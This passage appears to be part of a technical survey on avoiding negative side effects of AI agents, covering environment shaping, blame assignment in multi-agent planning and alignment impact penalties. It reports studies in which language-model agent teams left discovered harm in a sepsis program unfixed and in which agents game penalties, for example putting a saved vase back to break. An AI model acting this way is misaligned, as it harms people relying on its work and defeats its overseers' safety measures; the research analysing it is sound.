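The designer tries the barrier first because it has the highest utility. The robot plans again, finds that the task now takes an extra push, and returns no trajectories. The designer removes the barrier and tries the sheet. The robot makes the same two pushes, now over the sheet, and the penalty falls to zero, so the algorithm stops. With a slack of one push, the designer would have kept the barrier and the robot would have gone around.

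The size of the rug also matters. A sheet for a rug of 30 cells costs 6, more than the damage from one delivery, so the designer would leave the rug uncovered. Saisubramanian and colleagues let the designer spread the cost over many runs of the task. Over ten deliveries, the sheet costs 0.6 per delivery, which makes it worthwhile.

### What the algorithm guarantees

Saisubramanian and colleagues define three standards for the result:

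- Shaping is **admissible** if the actor can still complete its task within δ_A and the penalty is no higher than in the original environment.
- It is **proper** if it is admissible and also brings the penalty within δ_D.
- It is **robust** if every policy that satisfies δ_A has a penalty within δ_D, not just the one the actor uses now.

The algorithm guarantees only admissible shaping. It rejects any modification that makes the actor exceed its slack, and it returns the original environment if it finds nothing with a lower penalty. It can't guarantee proper shaping, because the list may contain no modification that reduces the penalty enough, or the one that does may cost more than the damage it prevents.

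Even the guarantee of admissibility depends on the designer's estimate of the penalty. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of slipping into a vase on each delivery. There is a 59% chance that five sample trajectories will include no slip, in which case the designer may conclude that the vase is safe.

The slack check compares the cost of the whole task before and after the modification. It therefore avoids a problem with the local rule in lexicographic planning, which can forbid detours that the slack allows.

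### When the robot's policy stays the same

A modification is policy-preserving if the actor's policy is the same before and after it. Let F be all the features of the environment and F_P those that affect the actor's policy. The actor always computes an optimal policy and breaks ties in the same way, so its policy can change only if a feature in F_P changes. A modification that changes only features outside F_P is therefore policy-preserving, so it needs no slack.

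The box robot's state consists of its coordinates and whether it is pushing the box. Because the state doesn't include the rug, the robot can't learn to avoid it, but the owner can remove, cover or move the rug without affecting the robot's plan. This makes shaping simpler here. If the robot had learned to avoid rugs, moving one could change its route, and the owner would have to check the new route for damage.

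Removing or covering the rug is also robust, because no route then brings the box into contact with it. Moving the rug off the robot's current route protects it only while the robot keeps to that route. A software update could make the robot choose a different route of the same length that crosses the rug's new position. However, to predict whether a change is policy-preserving, the designer must know which features the agent's model uses, and the framework doesn't give the designer that model.

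### Results in two simulated domains

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the algorithm on box pushing and driving. The box-pushing robot's actions slid to the right 10% of the time. It could dirty a rug or knock over a vase, each with a penalty of 5. The designer had 24 possible modifications, including moving the vase to a corner at a cost of 1. All were policy-preserving except those that blocked access. Both δ_A and δ_D were zero.

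With at most five sample trajectories, the designer could find a modification that avoided all side effects without changing the robot's policy. A budget of three modifications worked about as well as considering all 24, and it halved the number of trials in most cases:

| Trajectories observed | Modifications tried, full list | Modifications tried, budget of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 10 or 20 | 2 | 1 |
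| 50 or 100 | 6 | 3 |

The designer tried more modifications after seeing more trajectories, possibly because longer observation reveals rare slips and the designer then realises that the first modification doesn't prevent all the damage.

The driving problem had potholes instead of puddles, on a grid of 25 by 15 cells. Driving fast through a shallow pothole gives the passenger a bumpy ride, with a penalty of 2, while a deep one may damage the car, with a penalty of 5. The designer could lower the speed limit in some or all of four zones, at a penalty to the designer of 0.5 per pothole in the zone, or fill potholes, at a penalty of 2 each. Lower speed limits carry a smaller penalty for the designer but make the car's trip longer.

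The researchers varied the car's slack, δ_A, from 0% to 25% of the task's original value, and the designer's tolerance, δ_D, from 0% to 25% of the original penalty. Increasing the car's slack reduced the damage most. With a slack of 25%, shaping avoided all side effects whatever the designer's tolerance. At that slack, ten trajectories were enough to avoid them when the designer tested all modifications. When the designer could test only four, the damage fell as the designer saw more trajectories but never reached zero, so the shorter list had left out a useful modification.

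Saisubramanian and colleagues explain that slack is needed because the car must slow down or take a longer route to avoid the damage. But filling every pothole would also avoid the damage and requires no slack, so the result must depend on the costs assigned. Filling a shallow pothole costs exactly as much as one bumpy ride over it, so whether it is worth filling depends on how many trips share that cost.

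### Why feedback failed in these tests

The researchers also tested a feedback method in both domains. The agent followed its usual policy while a simulated person approved or rejected each action. The agent then disabled the rejected actions, trained a program to predict which other actions would cause damage, and planned again. If the new plan exceeded the slack, the agent returned to its original policy.

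Feedback did little to reduce side effects in either domain. The box robot had no slack, so it had to discard any plan with a detour. Its state also left out the rug, and the car's state contained only its position, so neither agent could represent what its bad actions had in common.

This is not a fair contest between the two approaches. The designer started with a model of the penalty and a list of useful modifications, while the learning agents lacked the features they needed. With those features and enough slack, feedback had worked well in the researchers' other experiments. The tests show that shaping can work under conditions that defeat learning. Saisubramanian and colleagues themselves present the two as complementary and compare their requirements:

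| | Learning from feedback | Environment shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's state description | Must be rich enough to learn about the side effects | Doesn't matter |
| Change to the agent's model | Add a penalty function | None |
| Human help | Give immediate feedback | Reconfigure the environment |
| What affects performance | Biases in which situations the feedback covers | How well the designer can predict the agent's policy from trajectories |
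| The environment | Doesn't matter | The user must be able to change it, and a file must describe it |
| Unavoidable side effects | Can't eliminate them | Can eliminate them |

Shaping changes the environment, so it can eliminate side effects that are unavoidable in the original one. It also works for harm that depends on a whole trajectory, since the designer evaluates the entire policy and doesn't need a penalty for each step.

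### More work for the user

Shaping makes the user responsible for preventing the damage, which involves watching the robot, understanding its trajectories, thinking of possible changes and carrying them out. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that the list of possible changes contains only those the user has the skills to make, and they leave automatic methods for finding useful changes to future work. Without a program that can test changes by editing the map, a user may have to move the furniture several times.

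In a user study for *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, 74.45% of participants were willing to shape the environment for a household robot, and 92.5% for driving. The alternatives to shaping may be worse, which is a stronger argument for it. Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their survey of side effects that people often overlook less serious ones when the only remedy is to withdraw the product and develop a new version. An owner who can cover the rug can keep using the robot in the meantime.

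The actor also has to solve its planning problem again for every modification the designer tries, which adds computation. Goal recognition design has a similar difficulty. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) criticises earlier methods for having to evaluate many modifications and often assuming that agents act optimally. It uses machine learning and gradient-based optimisation to find good designs faster, and tests the designs on people. A similar approach might help a designer estimate how a robot will respond to a barrier without making it replan each time.

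### Harm from the modification itself

The utility formula counts the actor's side effects and the cost of the modification, but not the harm the modification may do to others. A barrier that keeps the robot off the rug may also keep a wheelchair user out of that part of the room. Permanent changes can obstruct the robot's own later tasks or cause new side effects, and even temporary ones can interfere with other agents. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge these problems and limit their method to an agent that repeats the same task.

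*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* considers several actors at once by summing the designer's utility over all of them, and includes simulations with 10 to 300 cars. This works if the cars have similar tasks and the designer can predict all their policies, but it does not protect anyone the designer leaves out of the sum, such as a cyclist.

A designer could check the modification, as well as the robot's plan, for what Klassen and colleagues call goal side effects, by testing which goals each person or agent in the building could still reach after the modification. The protective sheet would probably pass this test, but the barrier might not. The test requires a list of everyone's goals and a model of what each person or agent can do.

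### Choosing changes from a model of what people expect

In *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024) object that shaping requires too much human intervention. In their method, a program selects the modifications to the environment, using a model of what a person expects the robot to do.

In the paper's example, someone asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps and expects it to use a watering pail. The robot uses a hose because that is more efficient. The water shatters the hot lamps, and the greenhouse catches fire. The person hadn't warned the robot because they didn't know it could use hoses.

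Sikes and colleagues measure the mismatch by counting the facts that are true in only one of the two final states. If the person expects {plants-watered, lamps-intact} and the robot's plan ends in {plants-watered, greenhouse-on-fire}, the divergence is 2. Since nobody knows exactly which plan the person has in mind, the program pairs each plan the person might expect with each plan the robot might carry out, and computes the smallest and largest divergence across all pairs. It then searches for the fewest modifications to the environment that make the smallest divergence zero and keep the largest within a chosen limit.

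A planner can compute the smallest and largest divergence with a compilation much like the ones for counting side effects. It plans once with the person's model and once with the robot's, then compares the final states fact by fact. A large penalty for each disagreement makes it find the smallest divergence, and a large penalty for each agreement makes it find the largest. On 25 problems from five standard domains, simply going through the possible designs took about 1.5 to 5.4 times as long as the paper's method.

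The largest divergence is a very cautious measure because it includes plans that no sensible robot would choose. Moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse would make a cost-minimising robot use the pail. But the robot could still fetch the hose, so the largest divergence would remain 2, and the program has to remove the hose.

The robot's model must also predict the fire. If the model omits the effect of cold water on hot lamps, the program finds no divergence and leaves the hose where it is. The method of Saisubramanian and colleagues can handle that omission, but only because a person who has noticed the damage supplies the missing knowledge. Sikes and colleagues reduce the user's work when the model includes the harm and the user has misjudged what the robot can do.

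### Recent uses of the idea

Work from 2025 and 2026 applies environment design to other purposes. In *EnvHarness* (2026), a program reshapes the environments in which AI agents train. It may block or alter an agent's actions, change what the agent observes, or change the starting state, but its instructions are to keep the task solvable and to prefer small changes. These instructions resemble the limits on the designer in environment shaping, although the program changes environments to improve training rather than to reduce damage.

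*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) is closer to preventing side effects. It proposes data systems that let software agents try alternatives on separate branches, so that a failed attempt doesn't corrupt shared data. These systems also enforce rules on how agents access, combine and release data. Like the protective sheet, a branch limits damage without requiring the agent to know what damage it might do. As long as mistakes stay within the branch, it also covers ones nobody has seen yet, which the sheet does not.

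With several agents, a designer can also change the environment indirectly, because each agent is part of the others' environment. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes intervening on one agent rather than on the fixed surroundings. The change in that agent's behavior alters the conditions under which the others learn and act.

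## Joint side effects and blame in multi-agent planning

A joint side effect is one that several agents produce together but that few or none of them would produce alone. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) gives the example of warehouse robots carrying large shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot holds up a human worker briefly, but several at once can shut workers out of the area.

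In the corridor, the harm comes from the robots being there at the same time, so testing one robot at a time doesn't reveal it. Each robot may be good at its own task, and each plan passes a separate check for changed facts or blocked goals. Klassen and colleagues consider other agents in their methods, but they assume that those agents start only after the first one has finished.

### Why a shared penalty ties the plans together

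Suppose that robots A and B each have to deliver a large shelf. The corridor takes five steps and the way around it takes seven. Blocking the corridor takes both robots and carries a penalty of 10.

| Robot A | Robot B | Total steps | Joint penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Corridor | 10 | 10 |
| Corridor | Way round | 12 | 0 |
| Way round | Corridor | 12 | 0 |
| Way round | Way round | 14 | 0 |

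If the robots know nothing about the workers, both take the corridor. If they then learn about the penalty and replan separately, each expecting the other to stay in the corridor, both go round, which wastes two steps. In the best outcome, exactly one robot goes round, but neither can tell from its own model which robot that should be.

Without the penalty, the robots don't have to agree on anything. Their joint problem is a decentralised MDP, in which several agents each choose their own actions. Each robot's movements depend only on its own state and action, and the reward for the tasks is a sum with one term per robot:

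R(s, a) = R₁(s₁, a₁) + … + Rₘ(sₘ, aₘ)

Each robot can maximise its own term, so the problem splits into m ordinary MDPs. If each robot's state is just its position, 25 robots on a 20 by 20 grid have 400 states each, or 10,000 in total. A planner that treated them as one system would have to handle 400²⁵ joint states, or about 10⁶⁵.

The joint penalty depends on the combination of routes the robots take, and no sum of individual penalties can reproduce it. If each robot had one penalty for the corridor and another for the way round, the first and last rows of the table would together contain the same four penalties as the two middle rows, so the two pairs would have equal totals. The middle rows add up to zero and the last row is zero, so the first row would also have to be zero, but it is 10. Any method that gives each robot its own penalty can therefore only approximate the joint penalty.

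### Social laws

An older remedy is to restrict the robots in advance with social laws, which forbid certain actions in certain situations, much as traffic rules do. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied laws that designers choose before the agents start work, with mobile robots as their first application. In the corridor, a law could forbid a robot with a large shelf from entering while another one is inside.

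A good social law keeps agents from interfering with each other but still lets them achieve their goals. Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, formalised these requirements and checked whether a proposed law meets them by compiling the problem to classical planning. Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas (2020), in *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS*, searched for such laws automatically, using this check to recognise a good law and the check's results to guide the search.

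*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to actions with uncertain outcomes and to rewards instead of goals. In its simplest example, two agents start in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid and want to swap places. Each can go through either of the other two cells, and they collide if they choose the same one. A law that permits only clockwise movement sends them through different cells, so both arrive.

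To compare laws, Fernandez and colleagues compute Eᵢ, the reward agent i could expect if the others stuck to a default behaviour such as standing still. A system is α-robust if every agent still gets at least α · Eᵢ when all of them follow policies that are optimal under that assumption. A strict law tends to raise α but lower Eᵢ. For example, a strict law with α = 1 and Eᵢ = 60 guarantees the agent 60, while a looser law with α = 0.7 and Eᵢ = 100 guarantees 70. In their simulations, agents could move fast and risk slipping, or move slowly and safely. A law requiring slow movement helped agents that passed each other in opposite lanes. When agents swapped corners clockwise, the law helped on short grids and did harm on longer ones.

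Social laws let each robot keep planning for itself, which makes them attractive when somebody can foresee the problem. But they only protect the agents in the model from each other. Robots that never get in each other's way may still block a worker, unless the designer models the worker as another agent with a destination. The theory also assumes that agents obey the law, but Tennenholtz (1998) points out that some laws might be irrational for agents with different designers to follow.

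### Dividing the penalty with RECON

Rustagi and Saisubramanian let the robots make their plans first and correct them afterwards. They call their algorithm RECON, short for Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Each robot computes the best policy for its own task, known as its naive policy.
2. A central monitor estimates the joint penalty that these policies incur together.
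3. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, RECON divides it among the robots according to how much each could have reduced it.
4. Each robot adds its share to its model as a second reward function and plans again, with its task first and side effects second.

In the third step, RECON compares the present joint state with its counterfactual neighbours. These are states that differ from it only in features that cause the side effect and that robots can change, such as the size of the shelf a robot is carrying. For each robot, RECON considers the neighbours that are reachable from the start and that the robot could bring about by itself. In the corridor, these are the states where all the robots are in the same places but that robot has a smaller shelf or none.

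Rustagi and Saisubramanian leave out the robots' locations because changing them gives no information about the effect of several large shelves. This is debatable, since taking a shelf out of the corridor also unblocks the corridor. The warehouse robots also have particular shelves to deliver, so when they replan, they can change their routes more easily than their loads.

Each robot gets a score b, which RECON converts into its share of the blame, B:

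bᵢ(s) = ½ [R* + ε + (R_N(s) − min R_N(s′))]

Bᵢ(s) = R_N(s) · bᵢ(s) / Σⱼ bⱼ(s)

R_N(s) is the current joint penalty, and the minimum is taken over robot i's counterfactual neighbours s′. R* is the largest joint penalty possible in any state, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose that the largest possible penalty is 10 and the present one is 6. Robot A could cut it to 2, and robot B cannot cut it at all. Ignoring ε, the scores are

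b_A = ½ (10 + 6 − 2) = 7 and b_B = ½ (10 + 6 − 6) = 5

and the shares are

B_A = 6 × 7/12 = 3.5 and B_B = 6 × 5/12 = 2.5

### Charging a robot for what it cannot change

According to Rustagi and Saisubramanian, the formula assigns blame in proportion to an agent's ability to reduce side effects, so that agents already doing their best get a smaller penalty than others. B does get a smaller penalty than A, but if blame were proportional to ability, A would get 6 and B would get zero.

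The difference comes from R*, which the formula adds to every robot's score to keep blame from becoming negative. Without it, a robot could receive negative blame if all its alternatives were worse than what it is doing. Adding R* also leaves the scores close together. As long as every robot could at least keep the penalty at its current level, no robot's share can be more than twice another's.

In a large team, most of the blame therefore goes to robots that cannot reduce the penalty. Suppose one robot out of 25 could remove the whole penalty of 6 by itself and the other 24 have no influence on it. The capable robot scores 8 and the others score 5 each, so the capable robot's share of the blame is 0.375 and the others together get 5.625, or 94% of the total.

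This matters beyond fairness because the shares become penalties in the robots' models, so B may use its slack on a detour that leaves the joint penalty at 6. In any one state, though, the formula still ranks the robots correctly by how much they could help, which is useful if only the robots with the most blame will change their plans.

### Difference rewards and Shapley values

A difference reward compares the team's result with and without a given agent. The Shapley value is a weighted average, over every possible group of the other agents, of how much more the group could improve the result if the agent joined it. The table applies both to three cases with a present penalty of 6 and a largest possible penalty of 10. In the first case, B can't help even if A changes its behaviour too. In the other two, the corridor is blocked whenever at least two large shelves are in it.

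| Method | A can cut the penalty to 2, B can't help | Two robots block the corridor | Three robots block the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECON | 3.5 for A, 2.5 for B | 3 each | 2 each |
| Difference reward | 4 for A, 0 for B | 6 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | 4 for A, 0 for B | 3 each | 2 each |

Difference rewards treat B fairly but can fail badly on joint side effects. With two robots in the corridor, either could unblock it by leaving, so each gets the full blame and the total is twice the actual penalty. With three robots, none can unblock it alone, so none is blamed and none has a reason to leave. RECON assigns the same blame as the Shapley value in both cases. The constant R* is unfair to B, but it also keeps the blame from vanishing when the robots can help only by acting together.

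Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, examine such methods systematically. They divide only the avoidable part of the loss, whereas RECON divides the whole penalty of 6, including the 2 that neither robot can prevent. One property they want is that an agent gets no blame if it couldn't improve the result together with any group of the others. The Shapley value and the difference-style method they test both have this property, but RECON's formula doesn't, as B's share shows.

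The Shapley value has a flaw of its own, which is that an agent can get more blame for acting better. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated two agents that steer the same vehicle through a grid, where one can override the other's mistakes at a cost. The overriding agent did not get the least blame when its model of its partner was correct, so the Shapley value gave it no incentive to be accurate. They proved that no method can meet all four of these demands:

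- The shares add up to the whole avoidable loss.
- Agents that contribute equally get equal blame.
- Agents that contribute nothing get none.
- An agent never gets more blame for a policy that improves the result.

Their own proposal, average participation, weakens the first and last demands and assigns less blame in total.

Shapley values are also slow to compute. With 100 agents, an exact calculation must consider about 6 × 10²⁹ groups for each agent. RECON examines each robot's alternatives separately, so its computation time grows far more slowly with the size of the team. For a large team, RECON's rough division of blame is more useful than an exact one that no computer can finish calculating. A designer could probably still improve RECON by reducing the constant.

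### Simulations and a test with two robots

The shares cover only situations that arise under the naive policies. If the robots move to a second corridor, they may block it too, because their new models contain no penalty for blocking it. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore also tested generalised versions, which learn to predict penalties in new situations. One version also learns from the counterfactual neighbours.

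In the warehouse, these predictions depend on the size and status of a robot's own shelf and on whether the robot is in a corridor, but not on whether another robot is there. A robot that has learned the penalty would therefore avoid even an empty corridor, and if both robots in the earlier example learned it, both would go round. Having only some robots replan reduces these unnecessary detours.

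The simulations covered the warehouse and two other domains. In one, underwater robots collect chemical samples and may damage coral when several carry samples near it. In the other, kitchen robots should keep ingredients away from garbage bins. In tests with 25 robots, the researchers varied the share that replanned from 10% to 100%, starting with the robots that had the most blame. RECON reduced the side effects considerably without changing most robots' policies. When half the robots replanned, RECON and its generalised versions had lower penalties than the other methods in all three domains and with different numbers of robots.

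The penalty in these tests grew with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, on the reasoning that an eleventh robot in a blocked corridor makes hardly any difference. In its simplest form, the penalty for N robots is log(N + 1), or 0.69 for one robot, 1.10 for two and 2.48 for eleven. The first robot adds the most, which fits poorly with the premise that robots do little or no harm alone.

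Run time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots. With 100 robots, the methods took this many minutes on average:

| Domain | Considerate reward | Difference reward | RECON | Generalised RECON with counterfactual data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater samples | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Kitchen | 121.3 | 174.4 | 205.1 | 288 |
| Warehouse | 9.1 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 19.0 |

The considerate-reward method, adapted from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, is fast because each robot treats the others as part of its environment. RECON took longer than both alternatives but solved problems whose joint state space no planner could search.

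The researchers also ran the underwater task on land with two small wheeled robots, on a map where the robots could not avoid every side effect. This is how often they encountered one:

| Method | Side-effect encounters |
|---|---|
| Naive policies | 40.33% |
| Difference reward | 38.86% |
| Considerate reward | 46.83% |
| Generalised RECON with counterfactual data | 10.33% |

Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute the poor result for considerate reward to the small team size, since a small team incurs lower joint penalties and each robot therefore has less reason to be cautious. The improvement with RECON is large, but a test with two robots can't show how well it coordinates many. The penalty in this test also applied when only one robot was in a harmful place, so part of the improvement may come from avoiding side effects that a robot causes alone.

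The robots start with no information about side effects, but RECON depends on a monitor that already has a model of them, supplied by either its designer or human feedback. If nobody has realised that workers need the corridor, the monitor computes a joint penalty of zero, and RECON has no penalty to divide among the robots.

### Choosing actions together

Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, leave the penalty joint and have the robots coordinate their actions. In their main example, robots push boxes in adjacent rooms, and the floors make a loud noise when neighbours push at the same time. The method requires a graph that shows which groups of robots can cause a side effect together. The joint penalty is then a sum over these groups:

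R_N(s, a) = Σ R_g(s_g, a_g)

where s_g and a_g are the states and actions of the robots in group g. The robots learn in a simulator that supplies penalties based on human feedback:

1. Each robot learns the value of its actions for its own task and keeps only those within its slack.
2. One robot in each group keeps a table of how much side effect to expect from each combination of the group's actions, and updates it as they learn.
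3. At every step, the robots exchange messages to find the combination of remaining actions with the lowest total penalty.

The last step is a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which each agent sets its own variable and each cost depends on only a few agents. Solving this problem for the two robots with large shelves could send just one of them on a detour, which separate replanning failed to do. A group of robots may therefore be able to avoid a side effect that one robot can't avoid alone.

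Choudhury and colleagues tested their coordination method on box pushing with four to seven robots, comparing it with a method that splits each group's penalty equally and lets the robots learn separately. Coordination left fewer side effects in every setup, and with seven robots it removed 90% of them. Six robots gave up an average of 2.57% of their task value with coordination and 9.47% with equal splitting, while seven robots gave up 35.91% and 45.65%. The paper's conclusion that the method doesn't use much slack fits the smaller teams but not the largest one. The seven robots also worked on larger grids, so team size may not explain the extra loss.

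The method works best when each robot interacts with only a few neighbours. If every robot has five possible actions, a pair has 25 combinations, but a group of ten has nearly ten million. Adjacent rooms produce small groups, but a corridor that any of 100 robots may enter puts all 100 in one group. Rustagi and Saisubramanian developed RECON partly because distributed constraint optimisation is intractable for large problems. The robots also have to observe each other and exchange messages while they work, and someone has to draw the graph beforehand. Choudhury and colleagues leave groups that change over time to future work, so the method can't yet be used in many warehouses.

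Researchers who study learning agents have run into the same difficulty with safety limits. *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing methods because they set a separate limit for each agent, although a collision between agents affects the success of the whole team. A limit for the whole team would describe the harm more accurately, but it would make the agents' plans depend on each other again.

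### Teams of language-model agents

Two studies from late 2026 show that groups of language-model agents can also do worse than a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a program built by a team of nine than for one built by a single agent, though the safety gap on a news recommender was only 3 points. Team members were less likely to test the whole system or to fix harm they found, and across five Claude models these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and give every agent a written safety specification. In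 *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and had the agents share a resource. When Claude Opus 5 agents shared a computing budget, they achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for one agent that served all the users. Adding a leader helped with the shared budget but did little when agents placed a group order or booking. In those tasks, it helped to make the agents read each other's messages before they committed. Much of the harm in these studies comes from agents neglecting a problem or competing for a resource, so it includes more than the joint side effects of individually harmless plans. A monitor that splits the penalty among agents would help only if they acted on their shares, and the agents on the sepsis task often left harm unfixed even after they had found it.

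## How planning and alignment research on side effects relate

Most of the methods described so far come from planning research, but side effects are also studied in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers have mostly studied them in reinforcement learning, often without giving the agent a hand-written model. Both fields try to protect things that the agent's instructions don't mention, but they start from different assumptions, so some problems that are hard in one barely arise in the other.

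### How *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* framed the problem

Amodei and colleagues point out that a designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase but cannot list every other accident, such as shorting out a socket or damaging a wall. They give two reasons to look for a general solution. Side effects are similar across tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Side effects are also more likely to be bad than good, because the present state of a room may already reflect what people want.

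"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, outlines five approaches to avoiding negative side effects. A designer could define a penalty for changing the environment, or have the agent learn one from many tasks. The agent could be discouraged from gaining influence, so that a cleaning robot wouldn't bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. It could take other agents' interests into account. Or it could be uncertain about its reward and expect random changes to be harmful. The paper also points out flaws in these ideas. Under one measure of influence, a button that cuts off power to a million houses counts as only one bit of influence. An agent penalized for influence might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

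The paper cites both of the older lines of planning research, but only in passing. In a footnote, it says that side effects seem intuitively related to the frame problem and cites McCarthy and Hayes. One sentence near the end describes Weld and Etzioni's call to formalise Asimov's law and their focus on mainly classical planning, but the discussion of side effects doesn't use their constraints. This was a missed opportunity, because Weld and Etzioni had already asked how to drop the assumption that only the agent changes the world, and that question became central to alignment research.

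### Why distance from the start is a poor penalty

The simplest penalty for change is the distance d(sₜ, s₀) between the present state and the initial one. Amodei and colleagues call this "very naive", because the agent would resist every change, including natural ones and those other agents make.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who will eat it. The agent only has to walk to a certain square, which it can reach equally fast with or without touching the dish. Once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer return to the initial state and incurs a penalty. To avoid the penalty, it takes the dish off the belt.

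Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the plan with the fewest changes is a classical version of the same naive penalty. It causes less trouble in classical planning only because that setting assumes no other agents or spontaneous events, so the agent causes every difference between the first and last states. If the action descriptions included the person eating the sushi, its disappearance would count as a side effect, and a planner could reduce the number of side effects by keeping the dish out of reach.

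Alignment researchers instead compare the present state with a baseline, which represents what would have happened without the agent's interference. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would eat the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

However, the inaction baseline can lead to offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own work. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, where it would otherwise break. The vase breaks in the baseline, so saving it counts as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty.

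The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in the last step only. The agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it. But if the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase, so the agent is not penalized. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would follow from the current and baseline states if the agent remained idle, and compare the results.

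*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, describes a case where this goes wrong. A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. In the simulation the robot stands idle with the door open, so it receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a good baseline would let the robot undo opening the door but not rescuing the vase on the belt. They suggest using a causal graph to tell which changes are consequences of the task.

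Classical planning avoids part of this difficulty because a goal has to be true at the end of the plan. A planner with the goal of having the vase off the belt can't finish by putting it back, and minimizing the number of changed facts favors closing the door. But a planner could still undo the consequences of a goal. If the goal is only that the radiator is on, the warm room counts as a side effect, and the planner could remove it by opening the window and closing it again.

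Doing nothing isn't always safe. Lindner and colleagues mention an agent driving on a highway, which would probably crash if it did nothing. A designer could use a known safe policy as the baseline instead, but someone has to work out that policy first.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become for the agent to reach other states. If R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x, the penalty for being in state s instead of the baseline state s′ is

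d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where the sum runs over all states y in the set S. Krakovna and colleagues designed it to replace a measure that gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. It does distinguish the two, but the difference shrinks quickly. Suppose a robot can break any of 100 vases and repair none, and R is simply 1 for states it can reach and 0 for the rest. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so the penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. The other ninety add almost nothing, whereas a count of changed facts would rise from 10 to 100.

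Attainable utility, which Turner and others developed from relative reachability, measures an agent's ability to earn rewards instead of its ability to reach states. The designer chooses a set of extra reward functions, and V_r(s) is the most the agent could earn from state s if r were its reward. The penalty is the average of |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)| over these functions. Even randomly chosen functions were enough to avoid side effects in some simple problems, according to Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues. Because the formula uses absolute values, it penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Opening a door to a new room could therefore be penalized under attainable utility but not under relative reachability.

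### The two lines compared

This table compares these measures with two kinds of planning method: the compilations that preserve facts or other agents' goals and plans, and the learned penalty with a slack.

| | Preserving compilations | Learned penalty with a slack | Relative reachability and attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a side effect | A changed fact that the goal didn't ask for, or another agent's goal or plan that no longer works | An unwanted effect that the agent's model leaves out | A change in what the agent itself can reach or earn |
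| What the agent knows | Every action's effects and, where relevant, other agents' possible goals or plans | Its task, but nothing about side effects before it gets feedback | A state description that includes the damage, and what would happen if it did nothing |
| Does the world change by itself? | No | Actions can have random outcomes, but side effects follow directly from the agent's actions | Yes |
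| How task and side effects combine | The plan must reach the goal, and side effects decide between plans that do | The task comes first, and side effects come second within the slack | The agent maximises one sum, r − βd |
| What is guaranteed | The lowest possible side-effect score, if the model is correct | A limit on the loss to the task, if the planner follows the formula for dividing the slack | No fixed limit on the loss to the task or on the damage |

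Methods of combining a task with avoiding side effects give different results when the task requires damage. Krakovna and colleagues also use the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. With a weighted sum, the agent breaks the eggs if the value of the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking them. A fact-preserving planner breaks them whatever they are worth, because it must reach its goal. An agent with a don't-disturb constraint on the eggs does not make the omelette.

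The definitions have since become more similar. In their position paper on learned planning models, Klassen and colleagues redefine a side effect as a change in the real world that the goal didn't prescribe, whether or not the model predicts it. Dirtying the rug therefore counts even if the push action's delete list omits it.

### What the two lines took from each other

Klassen and colleagues write that alignment methods inspired their planning work "at a high level". They name relative reachability, attainable utility and a later method that rewards an agent for remaining able to do future tasks. All three preserve the acting agent's own abilities. Klassen and colleagues extended this to other agents' abilities, and they credit Turner with having informally discussed other agents' attainable utility.

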